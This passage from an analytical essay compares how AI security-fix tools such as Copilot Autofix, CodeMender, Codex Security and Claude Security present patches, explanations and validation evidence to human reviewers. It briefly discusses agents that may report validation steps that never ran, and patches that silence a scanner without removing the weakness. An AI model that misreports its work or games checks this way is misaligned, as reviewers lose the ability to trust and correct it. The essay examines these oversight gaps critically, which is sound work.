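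Since September 2026, when a developer applies a suggestion from Copilot's code reviewer, Copilot has also proposed a commit message based on the change instead of the standard one, according to GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026). A message written from the diff should usually describe the edit correctly, but it is more likely to misstate the purpose, because the diff may not show why the edit was made.

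The same update lets Copilot mark its own review comment as resolved when a later commit addresses it. Copilot can therefore raise a problem, propose the fix, write the message that records the fix and close the discussion. The developer still has to apply the suggestion, but anyone who later reads only the open comments won't see the exchange.

### CodeMender and Codex Security

Google's CodeMender relies most on running the patched code and least on written explanation. Google Cloud's *Fix code vulnerabilities and manage diffs* describes the command that repairs a vulnerability CodeMender has already confirmed with an exploit. The command applies a candidate patch to a copy of the program, builds it, runs the unit tests and replays the exploit. By default, the developer confirms each change to a file before CodeMender writes it, but an option approves every change automatically.

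The developer reviews a diff. The page mentions no written rationale, and the commands for managing the patch can display, stage or undo the changes but can't write a commit message. A team that wants a record of why the code changed has to write one or get it from another tool.

Some patches are hard to understand without a rationale. Popa and Flynn (2025), in *Introducing CodeMender*, presented a patch of only a few lines for a crash that looked like a heap buffer overflow. The real fault was in how the program tracked XML elements while reading a file. Google's announcement included part of the agent's reasoning about this, and a reviewer would need something similar to understand why the patch changed code away from the crash.

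CodeMender uses a model to check its patches. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026), in *Now in preview*, describe a model judge that checks whether a patch disrupts existing features, and Popa and Flynn describe a critique tool that highlights the differences between the old and new code. Both assess the code, so neither would detect a false sentence in an explanation.

Google also uses CodeMender in OSS-Fuzz, its free bug-finding service for open-source projects. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) reports that the service attaches patches to reports of memory errors in C and C++ programs after checking that each patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the functionality tests. During the beta, Google engineers also review the patches. Kilian and Ingram promise that maintainers will see a patch only when Google has "high confidence" in it. Like GitHub with its internal testing,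 Google uses this confidence to decide what maintainers see but doesn't show it to them as a rating.

OpenAI's Codex Security uses a different order. OpenAI's *Fix and verify security findings* sets out five steps:

1. Codex reproduces the vulnerability if it can and writes a patch without touching the developer's copy of the code.
2. The developer reads the diff, including any new tests.
3. If the diff is acceptable, the developer applies the patch locally.
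4. Codex reruns the original exploit or the strongest available substitute, along with the relevant tests. It also checks legitimate behaviour and looks for nearby ways around the fix.
5. The developer reviews the commands, the results and the "remaining proof gap", then decides whether to close the finding.

Reading the diff before the test results lets reviewers judge the patch before a clean log can make it look better than it is. The fourth step covers the two problems PatchBench exposed: patches that block one exploit but not similar ones, and patches that break ordinary behaviour. The documentation gives no success rates, so it's unclear how well Codex performs these checks.

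The proof gap is the most useful text in any of these designs because it can show what Codex didn't manage to test, which a reviewer can't learn from a list of passing tests. For the Math-30 patch, it could have been a warning that large samples were untested. A reviewer still has to trust that the list of gaps is complete.

OpenAI prefers executable evidence. According to its help pages, validation means trying to reproduce a vulnerability in an isolated environment before showing it to anyone. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security doesn’t include SAST* rates a full working exploit above every other kind of proof. That ranking is right for showing that a vulnerability exists, but less so for judging the repair, as Le and colleagues' exploit replays showed.

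### Claude Security

Anthropic's tool gives the reviewer more information about the vulnerability. *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes a detailed explanation for each finding, covering its severity, its likely impact and Claude's confidence that it is real. The explanation also includes the mechanism and the steps to reproduce the problem, according to a training course for Anthropic's partners. Before a finding appears, separate agents try to disprove it, and the tool drops it if they succeed. The developer can then inspect a suggested patch as a diff in a dashboard, and nothing ships without approval, according to *Claude Security*.

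Having agents try to refute a finding is a sensible response to the worry that a model can argue for anything, but it tests whether the vulnerability exists, not whether the model has explained it correctly. Hu and colleagues found that models often reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. A finding could therefore survive the challenge with a wrong explanation of how the vulnerability works, and the patch could be based on that explanation.

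The confidence rating has the same limit. It applies to the finding, but a reviewer who sees "high confidence" near a diff could easily think it applies to the patch. To help reviewers the way matched wording helped readers in Steyvers and colleagues' study, the tool would need to rate the fix separately, and someone would have to check that those ratings predict which fixes work.

### The designs side by side

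The table covers what the vendors' documentation describes. "None described" doesn't mean that a check doesn't exist.

| Tool | Text shown | Executable evidence shown | Stated confidence | Check of the text against the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Autofix | Explanation of the fix | None described; suggestions that fail internal testing stay hidden | None described | None described |
| Agentic Autofix | Summary, reason the alert closes, validation steps | Session log of the scanner rerun and other checks | A note if validation failed | None described |
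| Autofix for Azure DevOps | Alert details and explanation of the change | None described before the merge | None described for the fix | None described |
| CodeMender | Diff, with no rationale described | Build, unit tests and exploit replay before the patch is final | None described for the fix | None described; a model judge assesses the code |
| Codex Security | Analysis of the finding, remaining proof gap | Commands and results from the exploit, tests and bypass checks | The proof gap, in words | None described |
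| Claude Security | Mechanism, impact and severity of the finding | Steps to reproduce the finding | Rating for the finding | None described; agents challenge the finding |

Copilot Autofix and the Azure DevOps version fit the view that explanations help, since they mainly give the reviewer text beside a diff. Claude Security also emphasizes explanations but screens its findings first. CodeMender and Codex Security prioritize executable evidence. Agentic Autofix combines the two approaches by running checks before display and then reporting them in prose.

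No vendor has built a product around the risk that a persuasive explanation will lead reviewers to rely on it too much. Such a tool might hide the rationale until the reviewer had read the diff and the test results, or refuse to display any claim it couldn't connect to the code. FaithDetector shows that the second approach is feasible for claims about what an agent did. CodeMender avoids the risk by offering no rationale, but Google presents that as a way to fit into developers' existing tools, not as protection against overreliance.

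### What the success figures measure

Most of the figures vendors report are about speed or acceptance. According to its beta announcement, Copilot Autofix could repair more than two-thirds of vulnerabilities with little or no editing. This figure measures the patches and could be just as high if the tool supplied no explanation.

GitHub's *Copilot Autofix for CodeQL code scanning alerts is now generally available* (2024) reports that developers fixed vulnerabilities three times faster when they had a suggestion, and SQL injection vulnerabilities 12 times faster. If the comparison is with alerts that received no suggestion, part of the gap may arise because the tool is more likely to fail on complicated alerts, which take longer to fix. Even a fair comparison would combine the effects of the patch and the explanation, and some of the speedup could come from reviewers not checking the suggestion.

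Oliveira gave Zorz two newer figures. Organisations using the earlier version of Autofix fixed their backlog of alerts at four times the rate of those relying on people alone, and Autofix saved developers more than 1.5 million hours of security review time in 2025. The value of both gains depends on whether the fixes are right, because a wrong patch that silences the scanner also clears an alert from the backlog, and cutting an hour of review does harm if the reviewer would have used it to find a fault.

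Acceptance figures are even harder to interpret. Pixee, a company that sells automated fixes, reports a merge rate of about 76% for patches that come with concrete validation and match a team's usual patterns (Pixee's *Google CodeMender just validated autonomous patching*). Two very different groups of reviewers could produce that number:

| | Careful reviewers | Trusting reviewers |
|---|---|---|
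| Share of patches that are correct | 80% | 60% |
| Correct patches merged | 95% | 90% |
| Wrong patches merged | 0% | 55% |
| Merge rate | 76% | 76% |
| Judgment accuracy | 96% | 72% |

These rates are invented, but a merge rate alone can't rule out either case. Pixee also writes that when a fix has clear reasoning, "confidence goes up and cycle time goes down", which the persuasion view also predicts.

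GitHub's figures for Copilot code review have a similar weakness. Developers addressed 47% more comments on serious findings when Copilot used several agents instead of one, and they gave more positive feedback when it had more tools. Developers presumably address good comments more often than bad ones, but a wrong comment can also convince them, and acting on it or liking it would still count as a success.

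Google reported early on that open-source projects had accepted 72 security fixes from CodeMender. This is stronger evidence of quality, because Google researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it and the maintainers then reviewed it again. Popa and Flynn don't report how many patches either group rejected, so the figure doesn't establish an error rate or whether an explanation helped anyone find a mistake.

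### GitHub's standard for a fix and the missing data

In the November interview, Zorz asked what a security chief should change before running an agent on thousands of old alerts. Oliveira replied that each fix should come with an explanation of the risk and evidence that the weakness is gone and the program still behaves as intended. He also advised companies to expand use of the tool only when it reduces high-risk exposure without unacceptable regressions, not just because it can produce more changes.

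This is a higher standard than the one GitHub applied in 2024, when a suggestion needed only an explanation and a code preview. Agentic Autofix meets much of it. The main shortfall is in the evidence, because a CodeQL rerun can show that a pattern is gone even if the weakness remains. The standard also doesn't require the explanation to be accurate, or anyone to check it. Oliveira said that GitHub is accountable for the quality of the fixes it suggests and that customers decide what to merge. This leaves unclear who is responsible when a false explanation leads a reviewer to merge a bad patch.

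Oliveira prefers to measure progress by how much high-risk exposure remains in the code, rather than by the average time to fix an alert. That is a better measure of security, because closing alerts quickly reduces exposure only if the fixes work. But it would still miss a vulnerability that the scanner no longer detected, and it couldn't separate the explanation's effect from the patch's.

The simplest missing number is how often the explanations in these products are wrong. GitHub already has 2,300 test alerts with runnable code, and its staff could grade the explanations for a sample of them. The vendors also don't appear to publish how often their agents report validation steps that didn't happen, or how often reviewers merge a fix that carries a note saying validation failed. Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* states that Google publishes no formal evaluations for individual programming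 languages, so even the quality of CodeMender's patches is hard to compare.

Anthropic publishes Claude's severity ratings alongside separate ratings from outside security firms and maintainers, as described in its *About this dashboard*. If vendors did the same for the stated causes of bugs, readers could see how often an expert who had traced the bug agreed with the model's explanation.

A vendor could also test explanations directly, which researchers have barely attempted, by hiding the text from a random share of its reviewers. This would be slow on live projects, because some wrong fixes take months to come to light. A trial with patches already known to be right or wrong would give an answer sooner, and vendors already have the patches and the reviewers, and control what the reviewers see.
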